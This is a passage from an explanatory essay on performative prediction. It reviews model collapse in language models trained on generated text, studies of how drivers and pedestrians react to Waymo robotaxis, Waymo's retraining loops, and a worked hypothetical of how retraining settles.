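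Human text counteracts this, like the unaffected data in the theory of retraining. In this simplified setting, if new human text makes up a share α of each training set, only a fraction 1 − α of the previous error carries over to the next round. The average squared error then levels off at about 5.3 times the error from a single round if α is 10%, and about 1.3 times if α is 50%. Keeping all old text, including the original human text, and adding an equal amount of generated text each round limits the average squared error to about 1.6 times the single-round error.

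Experiments mostly support this. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model, each time on text generated by the previous version, and its predictions of real text got worse. The decline was minor when they kept 10% of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models of text, images and molecules collapsed when generated data replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

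Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*, but they use a stricter definition of collapse. In their analysis of regression models, even 1% synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. This is compatible with the other results, because human data can keep errors bounded even if they remain larger than they would be without synthetic data.

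In these experiments, the researchers created the loop by feeding a model's output directly into the next round of training. Developers of commercial models can filter their data, and people choose which generated text to publish. The experiments do not measure how much text from deployed models returns to training sets, or how that text affects later models.

### Has anyone shown that retraining settles?

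The cases differ in how directly researchers observed the reaction and in what they know about retraining:

| System | Evidence | Main finding | What is known about retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| School warnings | Comparison at cutoffs in a deployed system | Graduation up 4.8 points, but possibly no effect | Yearly, with no test of convergence |
| Search rankings | Randomized experiment with real users | Top result loses 19 points when it drops one place | Tested rankings nearly stable, but no retraining observed |
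| Policing | Mathematical model and simulations | Patrols can concentrate in one area | Simulated only |
| Medicine | Theory and illustrations | Accurate models can harm patients | Theoretical only |
| Language models | Laboratory experiments | Quality falls when generated text replaces human text | Decline is limited when human data remain |

Only the search experiment clearly measured a reaction to a deployed system. None of these studies follows a developer's successive models in real use and shows that they converge. Such a study would need the data that each model produced and some random variation in the predictions to separate the models' effects from outside changes. Retraining would also stop changing the model if people had never reacted to it, so observing that it had stopped would not be enough.

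## Do drivers and pedestrians behave differently around robotaxis?

Before Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public, Millard-Ball (2016) predicted in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that people would take priority over any car that always gives way. The essay summarizes his planning-journal article, which later studies date to 2018.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians and drivers play a similar game at a crosswalk. Today pedestrians usually wait, even when they have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no drunk driver, and its software obeys the law. A pedestrian can step out in front of it safely as long as it has enough distance to brake.

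Suppose that stepping out now saves a pedestrian T seconds, that the car fails to stop with probability r, and that the pedestrian would give up C seconds to avoid a collision. Stepping out is worthwhile if the expected loss, rC, is less than T. If T is 10 and C is a million, the pedestrian should wait whenever r is above 1 in 100,000. If the car is certain to stop, r is zero, and the pedestrian has no reason to wait, however large C is.

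Millard-Ball therefore expected self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centers, with pedestrians crossing at will and cyclists riding in the middle of the lane. He also thought self-driving cars might cut in front of each other, since the other car would brake. His argument assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* explains. As long as such cars are rare, a pedestrian who isn't sure may wait to see whether the car slows down.

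### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars

The same reasoning applies to a driver who wants to change lanes. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou tested it in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings from the sensors on Waymo cars. In the version they used, each recording lasts 9.1 seconds and gives the positions of the surrounding vehicles ten times a second. They kept 25,906 recordings from highways and arterial roads in which the Waymo car drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds.

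Their software searched these recordings for cut-ins, in which a car moved into another vehicle's lane less than 25 meters ahead of it. It found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles within 75 meters of the Waymo car. The accepted gap is the distance from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the vehicle behind, measured when the car enters the lane.

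| Measure | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median accepted gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median accepted gap at matched speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

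The median gap was about two meters shorter ahead of the Waymo car than ahead of other vehicles, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce (p = 6 × 10⁻⁸). But the two groups overlap so much that if we picked one cut-in from each at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo car would be shorter only about 57% of the time. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins where the vehicle behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h (291 ahead of the Waymo car and 1,007 ahead of other vehicles).

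Gaps under five meters, the most dangerous kind, were rarer ahead of the Waymo car. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that its reliable braking keeps such small gaps from lasting. But they measured the gap as the other car entered the lane, so braking could explain the difference only if the Waymo car started to brake before then.

They offer two explanations for the shorter gaps. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will give way, or they may unconsciously feel safer ahead of a car that brakes smoothly and predictably. Recordings of vehicle positions can't settle which is true because they don't show what the drivers knew or intended.

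### Overtaking instead of exploiting

The speeds suggest another explanation. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the Waymo car. (One passage in the study reverses this, which is impossible if the median car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster.) A faster car that is already in front is pulling away, and at the median speed difference the gap grows by almost two meters every second. Alhuraish and colleagues instead call the speed difference a closing speed and interpret it as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car to accommodate them.

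A driver who has just overtaken a slower car is pulling away from it, so they can return to the lane with a short gap without expecting anyone to brake. Cars that cut in ahead of human drivers had a smaller speed advantage, so they needed a longer gap to be equally safe. At the median speeds and gaps, the two-meter difference in gap between the groups would disappear after about 2.3 seconds. The matched comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because it matched the speed of the vehicle behind but not the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

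The study presents one cut-in in detail as representative. The Waymo car was 3 meters per second faster than the car that had moved in front of it, and the gap shrank from 7.6 meters to 5 before the Waymo car slowed down enough. Millard-Ball's argument would give us reason to worry about this kind of cut-in. However, the Waymo car was closing in on the other car at the moment of entry in only 61 of the 706 cases.

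The study also doesn't show that drivers cut in more often ahead of Waymo cars. The software found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of other vehicles as ahead of Waymo cars. Alhuraish and colleagues say this is because the Waymo car's longer following distance leaves fewer opportunities to cut in, but a longer distance should, if anything, create more. A simpler explanation is that every recording has one Waymo car and often many other vehicles. To compare the rates, we would need to know how many vehicles of each kind a driver could have cut in front of, and for how long.

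### How reliable are the measurements?

Some of the study's published distances are inconsistent with its definitions. The study defines the minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper distance during the lane change, including the moment of entry, so it can't exceed the gap at entry. But the median minimum distance ahead of the Waymo car is 12.10 meters, while the median entry gap is 7.58 meters. Ahead of other vehicles, the medians are 13.21 and 9.57 meters. The differences of 4.5 and 3.6 meters are roughly the length of a car, so perhaps one measure used the vehicles' centers and the other their bumpers. If so, the published definitions are wrong, and we can't be sure which measure needs correcting.

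The lane changes are also suspiciously short. Their median duration is 0.6 seconds in both groups, barely above the software's 0.5-second minimum, while the replayed example took 2.5 seconds. The software may often have recorded only part of a lane change or counted a tracking error as one. These errors could differ between the groups, because a Waymo car measures its own position much more accurately than that of a vehicle 75 meters away.

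*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) uses the same dataset. The researchers warn that the data contains inaccuracies, so they present their work as a demonstration of a method rather than as evidence about traffic. They classified the drivers in 7,636 lane changes as cooperative or uncooperative and estimated what each side gained. Games of chicken were rare. When they simulated repeated encounters, cooperation increased over time whatever the share of automated cars, which is the opposite of what Millard-Ball's argument suggests. However, they did not observe the same drivers over time.

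Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They describe the recordings as coming from San Francisco and Phoenix, though Chung and colleagues also list Los Angeles, Detroit, Seattle and Mountain View. Traffic may have been denser around some vehicles than others. A Waymo car leaves a long space ahead, which may make short gaps possible because a driver who moves into it has plenty of room to pull away. That possibility makes it hard to evaluate their advice that developers add at least two more meters of buffer.

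### Old recordings, probably with safety drivers

The study does not report when the recordings were made or who was in the Waymo cars. It cites a 2021 description of the dataset, so the original recordings date from that year or earlier. At that time, Waymo cars rarely drove without a human at the wheel. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, cite company figures of 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, compared with 20.9 million in 2024. Driverless trips began in San Francisco in 2022, and no driverless trips took place on freeways from 2021 through 2024.

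Most of the Waymo cars in the recordings therefore probably had a safety driver, a trained person who sits at the wheel and can take over. Other drivers would have seen someone in the driver's seat, and some may not have realized that the car was driving itself. Few could have had much experience with self-driving cars.

The study also pools all its recordings, so it cannot show whether gaps became shorter as drivers learned. It does not compare versions of Waymo's software, which would be necessary for estimating a distribution map. If the shorter gaps are real, they show a difference between two kinds of vehicle during one period.

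### Experiments with drivers

Robotaxis drive differently from people, so it is hard to tell from traffic observations whether people are reacting to how the car drives or to knowing that it is automated. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, solved this problem by using the same car and professional driver throughout. On some runs, the car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands less visible.

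Eighteen men took part in an experiment on a quiet road in the Netherlands in July 2020. They sat in their own cars in a parking lot while the test car approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment they would still pull out in front of it. They accepted significantly shorter gaps when the car appeared to drive itself. Some participants then read that the car was very safe and could accurately predict what other road users would do. Their average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, about 14 meters at that speed. Other participants read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, but this had no significant effect on the gaps they accepted.

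Participants also followed and overtook the test car. After overtaking, they pulled in closer to its front when it appeared to be automated, but they followed it at about the same distance either way. Soni and colleagues point out that someone who pulls in ahead of a car relies on it to keep a safe distance, whereas someone who follows it has to keep that distance themselves. We would expect this pattern if people trust an automated car to react.

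The experiment also provides some evidence of learning. Over successive encounters, drivers who followed the "self-driving" car for a while before overtaking it left a shorter gap when they returned to the lane. Drivers who overtook without slowing down first showed no such trend. The last three of the six encounters came after participants had read about the car, so what they read may explain part of the change.

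Because participants only signaled when they would pull out, a bad decision could not cause a crash. Most had technical jobs, and the researchers had shown them how to recognize the automated car. Several said that seeing a person inside reassured them. The experiment is good evidence that a label can change what drivers say they would do, but weaker evidence of how short a gap they would accept in traffic.

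Other experiments are less consistent. Soni and colleagues describe a German simulator study in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to pull out in front of automated cars at an intersection. They also cite a 2020 simulator study in which marking the cars as automated made no difference. Thornton (2017) reports that in GATEway, a British research project on automated vehicles, drivers at junctions pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated, but were not necessarily more willing to pull out in front of an automated car than a human-driven one.

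### Following an automated car

Researchers have studied how people follow automated cars more than how they cut in front of them. Most studies find that people follow at shorter distances, but the studies disagree about whether people drive more smoothly. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment with nine American drivers, who followed the automated car more closely and drove more smoothly behind it, according to a summary by Soni and colleagues. Alhuraish and colleagues also report shorter distances, but with more variable speeds.

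Studies of Waymo's recordings conflict in the same way. According to Alhuraish and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that people followed automated cars more closely and drove more erratically behind them. In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang found that people drove more steadily behind automated cars and that safety didn't change. They attribute the steadier driving to the car in front, whose speed varied less than a human driver's. A person following a smoother car has less reason to brake and accelerate, even without knowing that the car is automated. This would still be a reaction to the driving policy, but it wouldn't involve trust or exploitation.

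Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Soni and colleagues describe a Chinese field experiment with ten drivers. Those who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one, skeptics stayed further back, and neutral drivers treated the two alike. Chung and colleagues add that the drivers reacted differently only when they could see that the car was automated. If skeptics come to trust robotaxis after meeting many of them, the average following distance could fall even if the cars never change.

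### Pedestrians and a hidden driver

The first field study of pedestrians used a car whose driver was disguised as a seat. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues built a costume from wire mesh and a seat cover that let the driver see out and steer without anybody noticing him. They put fake sensors and a sticker on the car and drove it around the Stanford campus in early 2015, timing it to reach a crosswalk when pedestrians did.

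The researchers filmed 67 people, 49 at the crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 believed the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of it, both on a day when the driver deliberately drove less smoothly and started moving again after stopping. The others appeared to cross normally, although some hesitated.

These people did not seem to fear a driverless car or take advantage of it. The researchers had no ordinary car for comparison, so they could not have detected a small difference. Most of them were probably seeing such a car for the first time, whereas Millard-Ball's prediction concerns people who have learned from experience that the car will stop.

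### Sequential Chicken

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a possible remedy, a car that sometimes does not give way. Its software is based on a game called Sequential Chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. The game divides each path into boxes. On every turn, both sides simultaneously choose whether to move slowly, by one box, or fast, by two. Each tries to get past the crossing point as soon as possible, but if both reach it together, each receives a collision penalty, measured in seconds of lost time.

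Suppose the car is y boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x boxes away on turn t. The value of the game at that moment is

v(y, x, t) = the equilibrium value of a game with payoffs v(y − a, x − b, t + 1)

where a is the car's move and b is the pedestrian's, each either 1 or 2. The four combinations of moves lead to four later positions, so we can solve the game by working backward from the end. At the Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The probability of slowing down on any one turn rises toward one half as they approach the crossing point. Once one side slows down and the other does not, the side that kept going passes first. The car must always have some chance of going first, however small, because otherwise the pedestrian would never need to slow down.

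In the experiment, 27 volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 meters per second. To match its slow pace, the volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. A passenger in the vehicle could cut the power at any time. After each crossing, the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point to make a close contest more likely. The experiment produced 572 usable observations of a conflict, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them.

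Four meters from the crossing point, almost nobody had slowed down, but nearly everybody had by the time they reached it, much as the model predicts. The model fit best when it assumed that people valued avoiding a collision at 3 seconds of their time. By the calculation above, such a person would step out to save one second even if the chance of a collision were 30%. Soni and Fox expect people in real traffic to value avoiding a collision at something like millions of seconds.

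They give several reasons for the low figure. The vehicle was too slow to hurt anyone, and participants knew the passenger would stop it. The model also counts a near miss as a collision if both sides are in the same box, so the 3 seconds may partly measure discomfort when the vehicle came too close. The fit also assumes that both sides assign the same time penalty to a collision, although the vehicle's software used 100 seconds.

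All this makes the experiment a poor guide to behavior on streets, where a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 times as fast as this vehicle. It also included neither a human driver nor a car that always gives way, so it cannot show whether people treat the two differently. The passenger's three emergency stops still fit Millard-Ball's argument, because the participants involved said afterward that they had deliberately been testing the passenger's reactions and would not have been so aggressive without this safety measure.

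### Anecdotes and rear-end crashes

Some drivers admit to taking advantage of robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a video by a driver in Texas who goes ahead of Waymo cars at stop signs when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. The article also quotes local residents who think Waymo cars have become more aggressive. The video is evidence that at least one person reasons as Millard-Ball predicted. It doesn't show how many others do, or whether their number is growing.

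If people cut in closer ahead of robotaxis and follow them more closely, we might expect more rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 through 2024, excluding freeways. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars in 13 two-vehicle crashes over about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 22 over the same distance, so the Waymo rate was 40% lower. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, which doesn't quite rule out equal rates.

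A short gap ahead of a Waymo car also increases the risk that the Waymo car will hit the vehicle cutting in. But Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle in only two crashes involving two vehicles, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. Allowing for uncertainty, the Waymo rate was at least 63% lower.

These rates depend partly on judgment. During those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving self-driving cars, but human drivers often don't report minor crashes. So Teoh and colleagues read each incident's description and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The human crashes also came from wider areas than Waymo operated in.

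The low crash rates are consistent with the shorter gaps. The crashes involved driverless cars on ordinary streets, while the cut-in recordings are mostly older and include highways. Even on the same roads, drivers could cut in closer without causing more crashes if the Waymo cars braked early and gently enough. That braking would make passengers' trips longer, but crash reports do not record delays.

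## Does the theory describe how robotaxis and road users adapt to each other?

The traffic recordings and experiments compare people's reactions to two kinds of vehicle. None tracks how those reactions change from one version of a robotaxi's software to the next, which is what performative prediction is about. If θ is the driving policy and D(θ) is the traffic around it, a single case z might be one cut-in, with the positions and speeds of both vehicles. The loss might be the error in the software's prediction of what the other driver does. Retraining means using the fleet's recordings, or logs, to build the next version.

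Nobody appears to have published an application of the theory to how robotaxis and road users adapt to each other. The main traffic example in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues is a navigation app. The closest work on driving comes from control engineering. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that has to pass a pedestrian. The car plans to stay outside a radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path. After the car has followed the plan many times, the method measures how far pedestrians strayed from the predicted path and adjusts r. The new radius changes the car's plan, which in turn changes how pedestrians walk.

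Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write D(π) for the pedestrians' behavior under a policy π. They use a contraction argument like the one for retraining to derive conditions under which the radius and the policy both converge. But their pedestrians follow the same response rule in every round, so they react to the car in front of them without learning from earlier cars.

### How Waymo uses its logs

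Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. The inner loop takes place in a simulator and uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. The outer loop uses logs from driverless cars:

1. A program called the Critic searches the logs for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations and uses them as training data.
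3. The retrained software drives in the simulator, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone.
4. If the software also passes Waymo's safety review, the company deploys it, and the new version produces the next logs.

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving its cars, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the cars drive millions of miles a week.

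This process differs from repeated retraining because Waymo replaces some of what its cars did with what they should have done, so the logs alone don't determine the next driving policy. Other drivers' reactions can still affect the policy indirectly, because the same underlying model predicts other road users' behavior for the car and generates their behavior in the simulator. If drivers cut in closer and Waymo trains this model on the new logs, the simulated drivers will presumably cut in closer too, and the inner loop will train the car to handle them. Waymo doesn't disclose in either post how much old data it keeps or how often it retrains, and both would affect whether this feedback loop settles.

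Some of Waymo's research avoids the feedback loop between model and data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. They left out all autonomous miles to keep the quality of the data high. Their models use five seconds of movement in a scene to jointly predict the next eleven seconds for the car and its neighbors. A robotaxi running such a model wouldn't affect the model's training data, but the model also couldn't learn how people treat a driverless car.

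### The change to assertive driving

Waymo's driving policy changed in 2025, and other road users noticed. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the company's cars in San Francisco were known for waiting at stop signs and letting other drivers in, but had begun to drive more like taxi drivers. One witness saw two of them change lanes at the same time in a tunnel. Another Waymo car set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. A pedestrian noticed a car accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn.

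Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt the city's busy traffic. For example, when a delivery truck blocks the lane, a human driver will cross a double yellow line to get around it, and Waymo cars now do the same. One regular passenger had avoided Waymo cars downtown because they weren't agile enough, and had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they maneuver as well as an Uber driver.

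In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley used four-way stops as an example of how Waymo cars' driving has changed. When a Waymo car and another car arrived together, the Waymo car always used to let the other go first. Now, a Waymo car that arrives first is more likely to go.

Ludwick's explanation fits Millard-Ball's prediction that cars that always give way would make slow progress in dense cities. But Ludwick blamed the cars' passivity, not drivers who had learned to exploit it. A car that never crosses a yellow line will get stuck behind a delivery truck even if no driver has learned to take advantage of it. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, but she reports no measurements of how often drivers did this before or after the change.

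Waymo also made the change by deciding that its cars should drive differently. If it had instead retrained its predictions on logs full of drivers pushing in, the software would have learned to predict this, and the cars might have become even more cautious. Ludwick declined to discuss specific incidents and said that the software is designed to follow the rules of the road.

### A hypothetical cut-in loop

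Suppose that a robotaxi's software has one parameter, θ, which is its prediction of the average gap in meters when drivers cut in. If it predicts smaller gaps, the car brakes earlier to make room. Drivers learn that they can cut in closer, so the average gap becomes

3.8 + 0.5θ

The company starts with recordings of human-driven cars, where the average gap is 9.6 meters. After launch, drivers cut in at 3.8 + 0.5 × 9.6 = 8.6 meters. Retraining with squared loss sets θ to 8.6, which makes the car brake earlier, and drivers then cut in at 8.1 meters. The next round gives 7.85, and the sequence approaches 7.6. As in the bank example, εβ/γ is 0.5, so each round halves the difference between the gap and 7.6.

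The first and last values are close to the median gaps that Alhuraish and colleagues measured ahead of human-driven vehicles and Waymo cars. But the response is invented, and nobody has observed the steps in between.

At 7.6 meters, the prediction is correct on average and retraining leaves it unchanged, but the gaps are shorter than at the start. A car traveling at 50 km/h covers 9.6 meters in 0.69 seconds and 7.6 meters in 0.55 seconds, so it has about a fifth less time to react if the driver ahead brakes hard. Squared loss does not measure this lost time. If the spread of gaps around the average stays the same, the performatively optimal model is no better, because the performative risk is (3.8 − 0.5θ)² plus a constant, which is also lowest at 7.6.

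Using older data would keep the gaps wider but make the predictions worse:

| Training data in every round | Settled prediction | Average gap drivers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Latest logs only | 7.6 m | 7.6 m |
| Half latest logs, half recordings of human-driven cars | 8.9 m | 8.3 m |
| Recordings of human-driven cars only | 9.6 m | 8.6 m |

The company could instead include safety in its objective. Suppose it values an extra meter of gap as much as a reduction of 2 in the squared error. The best prediction is then 9.6 meters, and drivers leave 8.6. But the company gets this wider gap by making the software expect a meter more than drivers leave, so that the car brakes later and discourages them from leaving less space. It would be better to keep the prediction accurate and change the braking rule, but this example has no separate parameter for braking.

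### When the reaction is stronger

Now suppose the average gap is 8.6 + 1.2(θ − 9.6). Drivers again leave 8.6 meters after launch, but the average then falls to 7.4, 5.96, 4.23 and 2.16 meters over the next four rounds. The following round would give a negative gap, so the formula must stop describing real drivers at some point. If drivers never went below an average of four meters, retraining would settle there. A prediction of 14.6 meters would also be stable, but retraining from slightly above it would widen the gaps every round, and retraining from slightly below would shrink them.

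*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that a penalty on the model can make retraining converge no matter how strong the reaction is. In the paper's linear setting, a penalty weight of twice the reaction's strength is always enough. For the robotaxi, we can adapt this by adding 2.4(θ − 9.6)² to the loss, which penalizes predictions far from the human average. Retraining then settles at about 9.1 meters, but drivers cut in at about 8.1, so the prediction stays about a meter too high no matter how much data the company collects.

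### Why logs from one version are not enough

The weak and strong reactions both produce an average gap of 8.6 meters after the first launch. The gap could also be 8.6 meters if drivers didn't react to the robotaxi and had started leaving shorter gaps in front of everyone. These three explanations imply sensitivities of 0.5, 1.2 and 0. The sensitivity is the slope of a line, and logs from one driving policy give only one point on it, even if they contain a million cut-ins.

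Deploying a second version gives the company another data point. If that version predicts 8.6 meters, drivers will leave 8.1 meters under the weak reaction, 7.4 under the strong one and 8.6 if they don't react. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of a linear reaction. In the weak case, the models predict 9.6, 8.6 and 8.1 meters. The second change is half the first, so the sensitivity is 0.5, and the company can calculate the stable prediction of 7.6 meters without retraining again.

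This method works only if nothing else changes. Suppose that growing familiarity with robotaxis reduces every gap by 0.3 meters before the third model is trained. That model predicts 7.8 meters instead of 8.1. The company therefore estimates a sensitivity of 0.8 and calculates a stable prediction of 4.6 meters, although the true one is now 7.0.

Running both versions at the same time would separate the versions' effects from such trends. But if both ran in the same city, drivers would form their expectations from the whole fleet, so the comparison would mainly show how drivers respond to a car's movements in the moment.

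Comparing cities would capture more of what road users learn, because they mostly meet their own city's fleet. Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A company could choose at random which cities get a new version first, wait several months for drivers to adapt, and compare the changes in drivers' gaps across cities.

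Even 15 cities might not be enough to estimate the sensitivity precisely. Suppose the two versions' predictions differ by one meter, and the average gap in each city also drifts for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of half a meter. The 95% margin of error for the sensitivity would then be about 0.56, so an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with no reaction and also with one strong enough to prevent convergence. Versions that differ more would reduce the margin, but would require testing more extreme driving on public roads. News and videos also spread between cities, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

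### Which assumptions hold on the road?

Most of the assumptions behind the original convergence theorem fail for robotaxis:

| Assumption | Does it hold? | Does a later extension help? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy always produces the same traffic | No | Yes, if the changes are slow |
| People don't remember earlier policies | No | Yes, if memories fade |
| The reaction is smooth and weak | Unknown | Stable mixtures allow any reaction, but need a convex loss |
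| The loss is strongly convex | No | Partly |
| Only one developer is learning | No | Yes, under stricter conditions |
| The developer has enough data | For cut-ins, but not for serious crashes | No |
| The model only predicts | No | Partly, through performative reinforcement learning |

Roads, seasons and public familiarity change the traffic that a given policy meets. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that the first model's influence still fades if the reaction stays weak enough. If the changes repeat, the models settle into a cycle. Suppose the average gap is 3.8 + 0.5θ in summer and 4.3 + 0.5θ in winter, and the company retrains every season. Drivers eventually leave 7.93 meters in summer and 8.27 in winter, but the software always predicts the previous season's gap. The stateful models of Brown and colleagues can also represent drivers' memory of earlier software, but only if the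 effect of that software eventually disappears.

The theory assumes that road users react smoothly and weakly to a change in the deployed model. Nobody has measured ε, the strength of that reaction, for a robotaxi fleet. Each driver either cuts in front of a robotaxi or doesn't, but the average over many drivers can change smoothly. It might jump if a popular video taught thousands of people the same trick. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* allows such jumps, but its guarantee does not cover the neural networks that drive these cars.

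The strong convexity condition fails because the models of Baniodeh and colleagues are neural networks. Mofakhami and colleagues' result for networks of a fixed size applies to squared loss, but Baniodeh and colleagues use cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the movement that occurred.

The basic theory assumes one developer, but each robotaxi company's cars are part of the traffic that the other companies record. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026), for example, describes a standoff that began when a Waymo car turned into the wrong lane. The theory of Narang and colleagues allows for several developers, but human drivers may also treat all robotaxis alike. Suppose that two companies predict θ₁ and θ₂, and the average gap is 3.8 + 0.25θ₁ + 0.25θ₂. A company that tested only its own software would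 measure a sensitivity of 0.25, but the sensitivity is 0.5 if both companies retrain together. The company would also get only part of the benefit of driving more firmly, since its competitor's cars would get wider gaps too.

Cut-ins are common, but crashes are too rare to provide enough data for detecting small improvements between versions. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo car, over about 50 million miles. If a new version reduced that rate by 20%, the old and new versions would each have to drive about 1.4 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. By August 2026, Waymo's total was more than 200 million miles, across many versions.

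A company can measure gaps instead, but the average gap may be a poor guide to danger, since the median gap ahead of Waymo cars was shorter even though gaps under five meters were rarer. None of the extensions of performative prediction solves this problem, which is one reason companies rely on simulation.

A driving policy has to act, whereas a lender's model produces a score and somebody else can decide what to do with it. A robotaxi company therefore cares about progress, comfort and safety as well as accurate prediction. It is uncertain how much driving improves when predictions do. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a predictor's average error on fixed data did not reliably indicate how well a car drove with it. Baniodeh and colleagues found that both prediction and driving in simulation improved as their models grew. These results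 are compatible, because making one kind of model larger may improve both even if prediction error is a poor way to choose between different kinds.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) addresses both control and memory. It proves that repeated retraining converges to stable behavior in an environment that adapts gradually, if the developer adds a large enough penalty to the objective. The penalty the theorem requires grows with the number of possible states to the power 5/2, so doubling the number of states makes it about 5.7 times as large. In traffic, every combination of positions and speeds is a different state, so the guarantee has little practical value for a robotaxi.

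### What other theories explain better

Game theory explains why people react. Millard-Ball, for example, derived his prediction from what pedestrians have to gain and lose. Performative prediction takes the distribution map as given, so it cannot predict how people will respond to new software without data or an added model of behavior. But a game's numerical predictions depend on payoffs that are hard to measure, as the Sequential Chicken experiment showed with its very low estimate of the penalty for a collision.

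Reinforcement learning is better suited to the driving itself, because braking now affects where the car can be five seconds later. It usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative prediction is a special case in which each action is the deployment of a model and the reward depends on the model's risk. If the data depend only on the current model and not on earlier ones, the task is closer to a bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines with unknown payoffs, except that the developer also sees all the data each choice produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment always responds by the same rules. That assumption may be reasonable during one trip, but not over a year in which drivers learn how the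 car behaves.

Simulation lets a company test rare and dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, if the simulated road users react realistically. Waymo warns that the traffic in a replayed recording is "completely indifferent to your actions". *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) found that popular simulators still typically use replays or simple rules for other vehicles. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), even the reactive version of nuPlan, a driving benchmark, replays pedestrians' recorded movements. Its cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead. A car that only follows this formula will never cut in front of a robotaxi in the expectation that the robotaxi will brake.

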